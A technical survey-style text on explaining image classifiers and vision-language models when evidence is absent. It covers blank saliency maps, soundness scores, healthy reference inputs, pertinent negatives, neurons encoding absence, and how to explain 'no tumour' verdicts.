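A fixed colour scale for all photographs avoids this, but it can make a map look blank when it isn't. A total of 5 points spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels comes to about 0.0001 per pixel, which is too faint to see. Printing the total and the largest value next to the map is safer.

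### Training an explainer to leave absent classes blank

Developers can also train a neural network to act as the explainer and penalise it for marking absent classes. *What You See is What You Classify* (Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues, 2022) does this for image classifiers whose weights stay fixed. For each class, the explainer draws a mask with values from 0 (hide this pixel) to 1 (keep it). Training rewards the masks for classes in the image if the classifier gets the labels right from the kept pixels and is as uncertain as possible when it receives only the rest. For absent classes, training takes the highest mask value at each pixel and penalises the average of these values. Only masks for present classes must cover a minimum area, so the best mask for an absent class is empty.

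Stalder and colleagues tested the trained explainer's masks on Pascal VOC. In photographs containing cats, the classifier's average probability for "cat" was 73 per cent. Keeping only the pixels in the cat mask lowered it to 61 per cent, and keeping only those in the dog mask lowered it to 6 per cent, close to the 5 per cent of a uniform guess across the dataset's 20 classes. With the dog mask from RISE, an explainer that scores pixels by trying many random masks, the probability was 42 per cent. The trained explainer's dog masks hid the cats almost completely, but they may not have been empty, since a mask that kept only the sofa would have had the same effect.

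This design is weakest for false positives. Stalder and colleagues used the photographs' true labels, not the classifier's predictions, to decide which masks to penalise. If a classifier reports a pedestrian because of a poster, training still pushes the pedestrian mask towards blank rather than towards the poster. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that predictions may be a better choice for a classifier with many false positives, and say that theirs made few on the training images. They chose true labels so that the explainer would also learn to mark objects that the classifier had missed.

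On a new photograph, the mask may also be empty even though the classifier reports the class. The explainer network receives only the image and draws its masks without running the classifier, so whether a mask is empty depends on what the explainer learned about similar images.

### Masks that support a label the model rejects

Another approach is to test whether an explainer can be made to support a label that the model rejects. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, take the idea from logic, where a proof system is sound if it cannot prove false statements. Here the statement is that the model gives an image a certain label, and the proof is a heatmap for that label. To grade a heatmap, they keep its highest-ranked pixels, turn the rest grey and record the model's probability for the label. They average this over every possible number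 of kept pixels and call the result $g$. If $f$ is the model's probability for the whole image, then

$$\text{soundness} = \min\left\{\frac{\max\{f,\ 0.001\}}{g},\ 1\right\} .$$

The score is low if the heatmap makes the label look much more probable than it is for the whole image. A second score, called completeness (unrelated to the completeness of attributions), is low if the heatmap makes the label look much less probable.

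Gupta and colleagues showed that masks can produce strong support for absent labels. They searched for masks that would raise the probability of a wrong label on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For a photograph of a ship, the network gave "cat" a probability of at most 0.00001, but a mask optimised for "cat" raised the average to about 0.18. For a photograph of a bird, a mask raised "frog" from the same level to about 0.71. By the formula above, the frog mask has a soundness of about 0.001.

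The positions of the grey pixels in the frog mask themselves carry information, so a search over masks can add evidence that the original image lacks. The mask doesn't reveal a frog that the network had partly detected in the photograph.

Selecting features can mislead even when the mask adds nothing. Suppose a linear model adds up six contributions, 2, −1, 2, −1, 2 and −1, and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. The total is 3, so the output is "yes", but if we keep only the three contributions of −1, it becomes "no". One remedy is to limit which selections count as explanations. If we must keep at least two features, and they must be neighbours, no selection has a negative total. Gupta and colleagues prove a similar result for linear models whose features are in random order.

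For images, they smooth the masks by computing them at low resolution and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. On ten ImageNet classes, their method scored 0.84 for both completeness and soundness, counting the worst label for each image. With a weaker smoothing penalty, completeness rose slightly to 0.87, but soundness fell to 0.65. This gain in soundness is a better reason for smoothing than making masks look natural to people, which had previously seemed to be its main purpose.

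An explainer can score well on soundness without looking for evidence. One earlier method also scored 0.84, because it returned the mask for the top label whichever label the user asked about. Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", and an explainer that returned a blank map for every label except the top one would benefit in the same way. They therefore also check completeness for the other labels to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 per cent.

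These scores depend on the model's own probabilities, unlike the penalty in Stalder and colleagues' training. If the detector gives the poster a high probability of being a pedestrian, a blank map rightly gets a low completeness score.

### A reference input that means "healthy"

Integrated gradients give a pixel no attribution if it has the same value in the input and the reference. A healthy scan would therefore get a blank map if the reference were a healthy version of the same scan.

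In *Visual Feature Attribution using Wasserstein GANs*, Baumgartner, Koch and colleagues (2017) used a related idea without a classifier. They trained a network to produce a map $M(x)$ that, when added to a patient's brain scan $x$, makes it look like a scan from a comparison group. They trained a second network to tell the altered scans from real ones, which kept the changes realistic, and penalized the size of $M(x)$ to keep the changes small. A scan that already looks like those in the comparison group needs no change, so in principle its map should be blank.

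However, Baumgartner and colleagues made maps only for patients and assumed the diagnosis was already known. Their patients had Alzheimer's disease, and the comparison group had mild cognitive impairment. A blank map would therefore have meant that a scan looked no worse than those of people with mild impairment, not that it looked healthy. The maps also describe how the disease changes the brain rather than what a classifier responds to, so they cannot explain a classifier's false alarm.

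In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explained a classifier's predictions using integrated gradients, with a generated healthy scan as the reference input. They object to black references because darkness can have a medical meaning. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, for instance, low values can be a sign of disease, but a black reference gives those pixels little or no attribution. They want a reference that is a plausible scan, closely resembles the input and contains no evidence of the disease.

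The healthy references reduced the share of attribution that fell outside the annotated disease. Compared with a black reference, the best one lowered it from 85 to 72 per cent for the pressure recordings, from 92 to 85 per cent for chest X-rays and from 65 to 60 per cent for brain scans. Most of the attribution still fell outside the annotated regions, but some of it may have been correct, because a classifier can use other parts of a scan.

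The experiment tested only scans with disease, so it doesn't show how blank the maps for healthy scans would be. An ideal generator would return a healthy scan unchanged, but real ones alter many details. When Geiger and colleagues used the raw difference between a chest X-ray and its healthy version as the map, 97 per cent of the weight fell outside the diseased area. Integrated gradients give little weight to differences that the classifier ignores, so a healthy scan might get only a faint map, but rescaling would make that map bright.

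The paper's formal definition also needs a change before it can produce blank maps. It requires a reference with a logit near 0, but in a two-class detector like the pedestrian one, a logit near 0 means the detector is undecided. Suppose a clearly healthy scan has a logit of −4. A reference with a logit of 0 would have to look more diseased than the scan, and the attributions would add up to −4. To get a blank map, the reference has to score about as low as healthy scans do.

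A healthy reference can hide the cause of a false alarm. Suppose a classifier reports disease in a healthy scan because of a hospital's stamp in the corner. Healthy scans have stamps too, so the generator that makes the reference may leave the stamp in place, and the stamp gets no attribution. Geiger and colleagues tried two generators. One uses feedback from the classifier to push the scan towards a healthy verdict, so it would tend to change the stamp. The other doesn't use the classifier, which avoids circular reasoning but makes it more likely to keep the stamp. Running the classifier on the reference is a simple way to detect the problem. If the classifier reports disease there too, a blank map means only that the two scans are alike.

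### An explanation with no pixels

The definition of a minimal sufficient subset allows it to be empty. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues note in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2026) that if the fully masked image gets the same label as the original, the only explanation is the empty set. The pedestrian detector scores a black image −5 and labels it "no pedestrian", so when masked pixels are black, the image of the empty street needs no visible pixels to get that label.

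The empty set correctly shows that "no pedestrian" is the detector's default for this mask. But every street the detector rejects gets this same explanation, including the one where a poster raised the score to −0.2, so the explanation can't distinguish near misses from other rejections. The result also depends on the mask. If a fully grey image scored +1, the detector would need some of the empty street's pixels to conclude "no pedestrian", and the explanation would no longer be empty.

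For the false alarm at +2, a black mask gives a useful explanation. The detector does not label a fully black image "pedestrian", so the subset has to include some of the photograph, probably part of the poster. The exception is a detector so faulty that it labels even a black image "pedestrian". The subset is then empty despite the false alarm, which is correct because the detector would have given the label without any of the photograph's pixels.

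Chockler and colleagues' software, ReX, would normally return at least one pixel rather than an empty set, because its published procedure adds the highest-ranked pixel before first checking the label. Users can avoid this by running the classifier on the fully masked image first.

### Asking vision-language models about absent objects

Vision-language models take a picture and a text, so people can ask them about any object, including one that isn't in the picture. A grounding map shows which parts of the picture the model associates with the object. *PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of making such maps for CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Given the text "car" and a picture without one, the existing methods, including Grad-CAM, still produced maps with clear peaks.

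Nautiyal and colleagues rescaled the maps for display, so the pictures don't show how strong the peaks were. Their measurements suggest the peaks were often weaker for absent objects. They tested whether peak height could tell absent objects from present ones for one of the existing methods. This test gave a score of 0.68 on a set of queries about people and 0.75 on a set about objects, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

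In *Tell Model Where to Look*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied where the map's weight falls. For each patch of the picture, they take the probability that the model's output layer gives to the object's name. They then divide by the total, so the map always adds up to 1 and can never be blank. This division also removes useful information, because the highest probability before dividing was usually greater for objects in the picture than for absent ones.

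When the object was present, 64 per cent of the map's weight fell on parts of the picture with rich visual content. When it was absent, 42 per cent did, and more of the weight fell on the background. For absent objects, the share was 57 per cent when the model wrongly reported the object and 41 per cent when it correctly rejected it, so the maps for false alarms were closer to those for objects that were present. This suggests that something specific in the picture often contributes to a false alarm.

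*AnswerMap* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The method cuts a picture into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip by itself, and asks whether it contains the object. Each cell of the map is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability for its column. If every strip gets a probability of 0.1, every cell is 0.01, so the map can be almost blank as long as nobody rescales it.

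In one test, a model answered "yes" 4,006 times when asked whether an object was in a picture, and 223 of these answers were wrong. The highest value in the map distinguished right from wrong answers with a score of 0.83, again on a scale where 0.5 is chance. *AnswerMap* describes a false report of an object as "anchored nowhere", but its own deletion experiment suggests otherwise:

| Answer "yes" | Changed after deleting the map's region | Changed after deleting a random region |
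|---|---|---|
| Object present | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| Object absent | 69.5% | 11.2% |

The wrong answers were more fragile, since random deletions changed 11.2 per cent of them. But deleting the highlighted region changed about six times as many, so most of the wrong answers depended on a particular part of the picture. For false alarms, the user can tell from the height of the map's peak that the answer may be wrong, unless the map has been rescaled. The user can also see from the peak's location what triggered the answer, which a blank map would not show.

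### Telling an empty map from a failed explainer

A user cannot tell from a blank map alone whether the model found no evidence or the explainer failed to show the evidence it found. For instance, the plain gradient can be zero for a feature that raised the score. An explainer network may also fail to highlight the object, or the attributions may be spread too thinly to see.

One solution is for the explainer to report how much evidence it has. Nautiyal and colleagues added a small network to CLIP that estimates, for each patch, the evidence for and against its being part of the object. If $\alpha$ is 1 plus the evidence for and $\beta$ is 1 plus the evidence against, then

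$$\text{map value} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}, \qquad \text{vacuity} = \frac{2}{\alpha + \beta} .$$

Vacuity measures the lack of evidence. A patch with no evidence either way has a map value of 0.5 and a vacuity of 1. A patch with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 19$ has a map value of 0.05 and a vacuity of 0.1, so it almost certainly isn't part of the object.

These two numbers don't separate "the object is not here" from "there is too little evidence to judge", because Nautiyal and colleagues trained the network to output no evidence whenever the object is absent. They did this to distinguish pictures without the object from the ordinary background around an object that is present. As a result, high vacuity everywhere may mean that the picture contains no car or that the network couldn't interpret it.

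The network is useful for detecting absent objects but far from reliable. It rejected about two-thirds of the queries for absent objects, and accepted 93 per cent of the queries for people who were in the picture and 87 per cent of those for objects that were. Without the special training for absent objects, its scores for telling absent targets from present ones fell to 0.56 and 0.57, close to chance.

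An explainer can also report absence separately from the map. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) identifies neurons that respond to words with no counterpart in the picture, and trains a linear classifier on their activity to flag such words. A flag like this makes a blank map easier to interpret, although the flag can also be wrong.

For an ordinary classifier, the model's score is the first thing to check. If the detector reports a pedestrian but the map is blank, the explainer may have missed the cause, the evidence may be spread thinly across the image, or "pedestrian" may be the detector's default output. Running the detector on a fully masked image tests whether "pedestrian" is the default, and the total attribution helps show whether the evidence is thinly spread.

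If the detector finds no pedestrian in the street photograph, the engineer can paste one in, confirm that the score rises, and run the explainer again with the same settings and colour scale. If the map stays blank, the explainer has failed. If the map highlights the pasted figure, the blank map for the original street becomes more credible, at least for pedestrians who look like that one.

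## How can an explainer show that a missing feature raised the score?

A photograph can get a high score for one class partly because it lacks the features of another. Suppose a neuron that helps a dog classifier identify Irish setters computes $t - h$, where $t$ is the strength of setter features in the photograph and $h$ is the strength of features of a rival breed, the Sussex spaniel. A clear photograph of a setter has $t = 2$ and $h = 0$, so the neuron outputs 2. Gradient times input attributes 2 to $t$ and 0 to $h$. If the photograph also contained spaniel features with $h = 1.5$, the output would be 0.5 and $h$ would get −1.5. The method therefore shows that spaniel features lower the score when they are present, but not that their absence raises it.

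The 0 is correct for the comparison that gradient times input implicitly makes, between the photograph and a reference in which $h$ is also 0, because $h$ cannot explain a difference between two inputs that both lack it. With a reference of $t = 2$ and $h = 1.5$, integrated gradients give $h$ an attribution of +1.5. If $h$ averages 0.3 in the background data, its Shapley value is +0.3. Comparing an input with others that have the missing feature works well for tabular data, where an applicant can get credit for having no missed payments because the number of missed payments is a column.

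In a photograph the features are pixels, and no pixel shows the missing spaniel. An explainer could assign the 1.5 points to the pixels where the spaniel's snout appears in the reference image. But in the actual photograph those pixels may show grass, and a reader would conclude that grass raised the score.

The plain gradient with respect to $h$ is −1 even when $h$ is 0, which correctly indicates that spaniel features would lower the output. This information is often lost in backpropagation to the pixels. If $h$ comes from a ReLU that stays at 0 until the evidence for a spaniel passes a threshold, a tiny change to any pixel below that threshold has no effect on $h$, so the gradient through $h$ is 0.

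### Neurons that encode an absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this phenomenon encoded absence. (Three of them also built the FunnyBirds benchmark.) Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in an input $x$ and 0 if it is not. A neuron with activation $z$ encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of $x$, if adding the concept lowers the activation:

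$$z(x, C = 1) < z(x, C = 0).$$

A concept here is any family of patterns that affect the neuron in the same way, such as pictures of spaniel snouts, whether or not people have a name for it. This makes the definition easy to satisfy, because almost any neuron with a negative weight will have some pattern that lowers its activation. A useful explanation identifies which patterns lower the activation and by how much.

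Hesse and colleagues use a two-part construction to prove that networks can encode absences. A neuron needs a negative weight from another neuron that detects the concept. It also needs a source of positive activation for the concept to lower. In $t - h$, the setter features provide that activation, but the neuron's constant term or an average over the previous layer could also provide it.

Fruit flies have cells that work much like $t - h$. Rightward motion excites them and leftward motion inhibits them, which helps the fly distinguish rightward motion from an approaching predator, whose growing outline moves in several directions at once. Hesse and colleagues built a small network that performs this subtraction and gave it a clip of something moving to the right. Integrated gradients highlighted the rightward motion, but the map didn't show that leftward motion would have lowered the output.

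### Pertinent negatives

Doctors have long used missing symptoms to explain a diagnosis. A cough, a cold and a fever could mean flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the medical term "pertinent negative" for the smallest addition to an input that would change the classifier's label. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal stroke at the top, which would have made the classifier read it as a 5.

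Their method searches for an addition $\delta$ to the input $x$ that minimises

$$c \cdot \max\Big\{P_{y}(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq y} P_i(x+\delta),\, -\kappa\Big\} + \beta \lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x + \delta - \mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $P_i$ is the score for class $i$ and $y$ is the original label. The first term falls as another class overtakes $y$, until its lead reaches $\kappa$. The next two keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. The last uses an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce realistic images, and penalises results that it reproduces badly.

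Dhurandhar and colleagues distinguish pertinent negatives, which are missing features whose absence supports the label, from features with negative attributions, which are present and count against the label, like the spaniel features at $h = 1.5$. But the missing stroke need not be an encoded absence for the "3" logit, because adding it might change the label only by raising the "5" logit. Comparing both logits before and after adding the stroke would show which changed.

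The method also needs a definition of "adding". In the handwritten digits, black means no ink, so brightening a pixel adds something. In a photograph, black pixels may be part of a dog's coat. Hesse and colleagues object that one then cannot tell whether a model relies on the black pixels or on the absence of a concept. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues had suggested treating the most common pixel value as empty.

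Members of the same group soon stopped defining absence by pixel values. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) note that adding to the pixel values of an object darker than its background could make the object vanish. They instead defined an addition as strengthening a recognisable attribute, such as makeup or the roundness of a skin lesion, without weakening any other, and used an image generator to keep the result realistic. One explanation was that a classifier had labelled a lesion "melanoma" because it was not rounder. The classifier labelled a rounder version "nevus", an ordinary mole. This makes medical sense, since melanomas tend to grow asymmetrically.

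In a survey of 100 people, participants rated pertinent negatives more useful than minimal sufficient regions, Grad-CAM or LIME. The format may have contributed, because the pertinent negatives were presented as text and the others as highlighted pictures that participants had to interpret. The text's accuracy also depends on the attribute detectors used to produce it. One explanation for why a face looked young was that it was not oval, but the detector for oval faces was only 63.7 per cent accurate.

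### Looking at other images

Hesse and colleagues avoid having to define an empty pixel. They propose two procedures that find the missing concept in images that contain it.

In non-target attribution, the explainer computes the attribution for one class on images of other classes. For example, it can compute the setter attribution on photographs of spaniels, which contain the spaniel features that photographs of setters usually lack. For a spaniel with $t = 0.5$ and $h = 1.5$, the setter neuron outputs −1, and gradient times input gives −1.5 to $h$, so the map can mark the spaniel's snout in the colour for negative values. Software that displays only absolute values would make the snout look the same as evidence for a setter.

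The other procedure is visualisation by minimisation. Researchers often study a neuron by searching for images that maximise its activation, which for $t - h$ would be images of setters without any spaniel features. Searching for the input that minimises the activation,

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z(x),$$

finds spaniel features instead. One has to measure $z$ before the ReLU, because the ReLU would turn −1 and −5 alike into 0.

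Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, that this asymmetry makes standard tools unsuitable for studying inhibition. They proposed looking at images that excite and inhibit a feature at the same time. For $t - h$, such an image would have strong features of both breeds, whereas minimisation favours an image with no setter features.

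Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that others had already used both computations for different purposes. For example, attackers compute a similar gradient to make a network predict a wrong class. Hesse and colleagues add the interpretation of the results as concepts whose absence matters.

Both procedures yield facts about a neuron or a class. Explaining why a particular photograph of a setter got its score also requires checking that the spaniel features are missing from that photograph and that adding them would lower the score.

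### The green pixel

Hesse and colleagues tested their procedures on a network small enough to inspect directly. Each image is 32 pixels square, with 8 to 12 pixels in some mixture of red and blue on a black background. Half of the images also have a single green pixel. The network has to decide whether an image has a green pixel, and it has one output for "green" and another for "no green".

The trained "no green" output again had the $t - h$ design, with a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. In an image without a green pixel, integrated gradients for "no green" highlighted the red and blue pixels. These pixels did supply the positive activation, but they are equally common in both classes, so a reader who took them as the reason for the label would learn the wrong rule.

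Non-target attribution corrected this. When the researchers explained the "no green" output on an image that contained a green pixel, that pixel got a strongly negative attribution. They checked this by adding a green pixel to images without one, which lowered the average "no green" output from 0.22 to −0.11.

Two-class networks can make the same predictions even if one encodes the presence of a feature and another encodes its absence. Suppose the two outputs are "green" and "no green", and $G$ is the evidence for a green pixel. A network with the logits $(G, 0)$ encodes the pixel's presence in the "green" output, while one with the logits $(0, -G)$ encodes its absence in the "no green" output. The difference between the logits is $G$ in both networks, so they give the same probabilities for every image. A developer who examines only one of the two outputs can therefore miss the evidence.

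### Patches in photographs

To look for encoded absences in ordinary classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took three networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classification step, they found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a patch 48 pixels square into a random corner of each one. The patch was either random or one of the patches that activated the channel least. These are the average activations:

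| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Pasting any patch into a photograph can lower the activation, so the random patches serve as a baseline. The least activating patches lowered it much further. The difference was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer ViT-B/16. An older method by Mu and Andreas describes some channels with logical formulas such as "water and not blue". Patches showing the negated concept had almost no more effect than random ones, which suggests that these formulas describe where a channel is inactive, not what suppresses it.

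These drops may come from low activation at the patch rather than a weaker response to the dog. For VGG19 and ResNet-50, the researchers averaged the activation over the whole image, including negative values, so very low values at the patch reduce the average even if the response elsewhere stays the same. For ViT-B/16, they used the lowest value in the image, which is even more sensitive to the patch.

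For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted along the photograph's border the eight image patches that activated that channel least. The predicted label changed in 84 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent with random patches. However, the patches can also add evidence for another class, as a patch showing a spaniel does for "spaniel". When the researchers isolated suppression by preventing any neuron's activation from rising, the label changed in 8.2 per cent of cases, against 3.5 per cent with random patches. So suppression can change predictions by itself, but it seems to explain only a small part of the 84 per cent. The researchers consider the test conservative because it used the patches for only one channel per photograph.

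The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, one channel important for recognising Border Collies responded least to patches from other breeds, including the Leonberger. This would help the network separate breeds that share most of their features. But the researchers chose three of each channel's eight patches by hand, so the published examples look more consistent than the full sets, which contain several unrelated concepts.

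### A shortcut that survives its removal

If developers overlook the effect of a missing feature, a model may still have a fault they think they have fixed. In ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, many pictures of benign lesions also show colourful patches, and a network can learn to predict "benign" from the patch. Hesse and colleagues made an extreme version of this problem by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and no malignant ones.

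A common remedy is to penalise the network during training if its attributions fall on the patch. Developers usually apply the penalty to the attribution for the correct class, which for these images is "benign". Hesse and colleagues compared this with a penalty that also covers the non-target attribution for "malignant" on the same images. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The first three columns are averages of the two classes.

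| Penalty | Patches on benign images | No patches | Patches on malignant images | Malignant only, no patch | Malignant only, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 51 | 2 | 99 | 0 |
| "Benign" attribution | 92 | 77 | 41 | 88 | 17 |
| Both attributions | 89 | 81 | 59 | 88 | 43 |

The usual penalty raised accuracy on images without patches from 51 to 77 per cent, but the network recognised only 17 per cent of malignant lesions that had a patch. The patch could still push the label towards "benign" by lowering the "malignant" logit instead of raising the "benign" one. The maps for "malignant" confirmed this, with a strongly negative attribution on the patch.

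Penalising both attributions brought the accuracy on images without patches to 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained without the bias. Adding a patch to malignant lesions still lowered the network's accuracy on them from 88 to 43 per cent (last two columns), so the network still depended heavily on the patch, though less than before. This suggests that the strategy only reduced the bias, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that it "successfully removes the bias". They also chose the strength of each penalty by testing on unbiased images, which a developer with only biased data couldn't do.

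The extra penalty also helped in other settings. When only half of the training data had the bias, accuracy with reversed patches was 46 per cent with the usual penalty alone and 64 per cent with both penalties. For a vision transformer, the gain was smaller, from 56 to 60 per cent.

Non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation needed for training in this experiment, and the added computation grows with the number of classes. For ImageNet's thousand classes, Hesse and colleagues suggest using minimisation first, then computing attributions only for the images it finds. In ResNet-50, those images had an average negative attribution of 178, compared with 112 for random images. The high figure for random images illustrates another limitation they mention, which is that attributions are noisy and a negative one does not prove that the network encodes an absence.

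Removing a concept from a photograph always means putting something else in its place, so every test only approximates the definition. The researchers studied only image classifiers, and mostly treated single neurons as the units that encode concepts. In networks whose neurons can also signal with negative activity, minimising a neuron's activity might find a concept that the neuron detects rather than one that suppresses it.

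### Should the missing concept appear on the map?

Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) argue in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* that an explainer should show when a missing feature raised the score. They set the weights of an image classifier by hand so that they knew its rules exactly. An image belongs to one class if a particular small pattern appears in exactly one of two places (the XOR rule). They argue that the explanation should show both the pattern that is present and the one that must be absent. Another class requires four places to be free of the pattern, and they would mark all four.

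Brandt and colleagues ran 14 explainers. Only DeconvNet, KernelSHAP and LIME partly marked the missing pattern in the XOR class, and none fully explained the class defined by empty places. They trace many of these failures to the ReLU, since explainers tend not to pass credit back through an inactive one. DeconvNet marked the right place for the wrong reason. The XOR class requires "A or B, but not both". DeconvNet passes back only positive signals, so it credited the missing pattern B for its role in "A or B", where B would have helped. It left out "not both", the condition that required B to be missing.

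A good argument for crediting a missing pattern is that its absence can be part of the rule. We can write XOR as $A + B - 2AB$, which gives 1 for an image with A but not B. The whole 1 comes from the presence of A if we compare the image with one that has neither pattern, and from the absence of B if we compare it with one that has both. A map based on an empty reference shows only the effect of A's presence, although the effect of B's absence is just as real.

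Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, also count every input to an XOR rule as necessary when the output is 1, including inputs that are off. They trained networks on simple logical rules and compared 14 explainers. No explainer consistently ranked all the necessary inputs above irrelevant ones, and XOR was generally the hardest rule. Because "off" was coded as −1, integrated gradients with an all-zero reference can credit inputs that are off, whereas it gives no credit to black pixels with a value of 0.

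Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scoring pairs of inputs, which can show that A counts only when B is absent. They also think XOR is rare in images, because a dog in a photograph does not rule out a cat. Photographs can contain both, but a classifier that must choose a single label can benefit from counting evidence for one class as evidence against similar classes. The Border Collie channel suggests that this happens, although lowering a class's score is a milder form of exclusion than XOR.

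The argument for marking only what is present is that users take a highlighted region to contain something the model responded to. In Brandt and colleagues' images, each pattern has a fixed place, so the map can mark where one is missing. A spaniel has no such fixed place in the photograph of the setter. Even in the hand-built images, the map depends on what "correct" means. Brandt and colleagues distinguish pixels that contribute to the score from pixels that would contribute if they were different. They use the first kind as their standard, but a missing pattern seems to fit the second description better.

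A photograph lacks thousands of objects, such as bicycles and teapots, and a map that marked them all would be unreadable. It seems better to mark only what is present and name the missing concept next to the map, with an example patch and the measured drop in the score when someone adds the concept. Adding a spaniel lowers the score more than adding a teapot, which is a reason to mention only the spaniel. If the missing feature has a definite place, as an aircraft's wing does, an outline in a separate colour could work.

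### Neurons that respond to absent words

When people ask a vision-language model about a picture, their question narrows down which absences matter. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, the 2025 study that trained a classifier to flag words with no counterpart in the picture, also tested whether the neurons behind those flags affect the model's answers. It used 600 pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow and one lying on a bed. LLaVA-v1.5 answered 95.2 per cent of the questions correctly when the right answer was "yes", but only 48.0 per cent when the question mentioned something absent and the right answer was "no".

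In each of nine middle layers, the researchers selected the 100 neurons whose activity differed most between present and absent words. These made up about 0.25 per cent of the total. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on the "no" questions from 48.0 to 41.5 per cent, and doubling their activity raised it to 50.5 per cent. Changing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. The selected neurons' activity also depended more on whether the word matched the picture than on which word it was.

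An absent word activates these neurons, whereas in $t - h$ the absence of spaniel features appears only as a zero. An attribution to neurons could therefore credit this activity for the answer "no", and the explanation could then name the word from the question. But switching these neurons off has a modest effect, which suggests that they are only part of how the model recognises an absence.

The classifier that flags absent words has a larger effect when its output replaces the model's answer. This raised accuracy on the "no" questions to 77.5 per cent and lowered it on the "yes" questions to 89.5 per cent. On a separate test with randomly chosen absent objects, replacing the answer lowered accuracy for objects in the picture from 90.7 to 78.7 per cent. An explanation based on these flags would sometimes list an object as missing when it is in the picture.

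## How should a verdict of "no tumour" be explained?

When a classifier labels a brain scan "tumour", an explainer can mark the bright mass that led to the label. For "no tumour" there is no comparable region to mark, because a tumour could have been anywhere and the verdict therefore depends on the whole brain.

A toy tumour detector takes scans of 100 by 100 pixels, each either dark or bright, and labels a scan "tumour" if some 10-by-10 square is completely bright. If a scan contains one such square, those 100 pixels explain the label. If a scan is completely dark, its minimal sufficient subset under a dark mask is empty, as it was for the empty street. We could instead look for pixels that rule out a tumour whatever the rest of the scan looks like. A grid of 100 dark pixels, placed where every tenth row crosses every tenth column, does this because every 10-by-10 square contains exactly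 one of them. But we could shift the grid by up to nine pixels horizontally, vertically or both, which gives 100 equally good grids, and each of the scan's 10,000 pixels belongs to exactly one of them. We therefore have no reason to include one pixel in the explanation rather than another.

A verdict of "no tumour" is hard to explain with tools that only run the model. Chockler and colleagues write that such tools typically begin by ranking the pixels. Their own tool, ReX, does this too, and its explanations for ordinary photographs average 3 to 5 per cent of the image. But Chockler and Halpern point out that a brain tumour can appear in any part of the brain, so there is no obvious ranking to start from.

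Heatmaps of negative verdicts are hard to interpret for the same reason. In the examples from *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023), the maps highlighted the border of the image both when the thyroid was healthy and when the model had missed a nodule, so a doctor could not have used them to tell the two cases apart. *TrustNet*, which detects strokes in CT scans, produced maps for healthy patients that were either nearly blank or highlighted regions of no diagnostic importance. Its developers consider both consistent with a normal scan, but their example maps for missed strokes showed diffuse or misplaced highlights, which a reader could easily confuse with the highlights on healthy scans.

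### Halpern's definition

Chockler and Halpern think that an existing definition of explanation, which Halpern published in 2016, already covers absences. It treats the pixels as causes and the label as their effect, and it starts from a set $K$ of situations that the person asking considers possible. For a classifier, each situation is an image. Let $X$ be some of the pixels in the image and $x$ their actual values. These values explain the label relative to $K$ if they meet four conditions:

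- Sufficiency: in every image in $K$, changing the pixels $X$ to the values $x$ produces this label.
- Necessity: in every image in $K$ that already has these values and this label, at least one pixel in $X$ belongs to a cause of the label. A cause here is a set of pixels that someone could change to get a different label, with no pixels to spare.
- Minimality: no smaller part of $X$ would do.
- Possibility: at least one image in $K$ has these values and this label.

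The chosen pixels have to guarantee the prediction whatever values the other pixels take in the images in $K$, whereas a minimal sufficient subset only has to do so when the other pixels are masked. The empty set therefore no longer explains the dark scan. If $K$ contains every possible scan, some of them have bright squares, and we need all 100 pixels of the grid to guarantee "no tumour", because dropping any one of them leaves room for a bright square. The grid also meets the necessity condition, since creating a bright square requires brightening a grid pixel.

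Real classifiers rarely allow guarantees of this kind. Halpern therefore also defines a partial explanation, with two numbers that measure how good it is:

$$\alpha \leq \Pr(\text{necessity holds} \mid X = x \text{ and the label is the same}),$$
$$\beta \leq \Pr(\text{the label is the same after we set } X \text{ to } x).$$

The probabilities depend on how common each image in $K$ is. Chockler and Halpern illustrate $\beta$ with the head of a cat. If we pasted the head onto every image in $K$, $\beta$ would be at most the share that the classifier then labelled "cat". A small head would change few labels, so its $\beta$ would be low.

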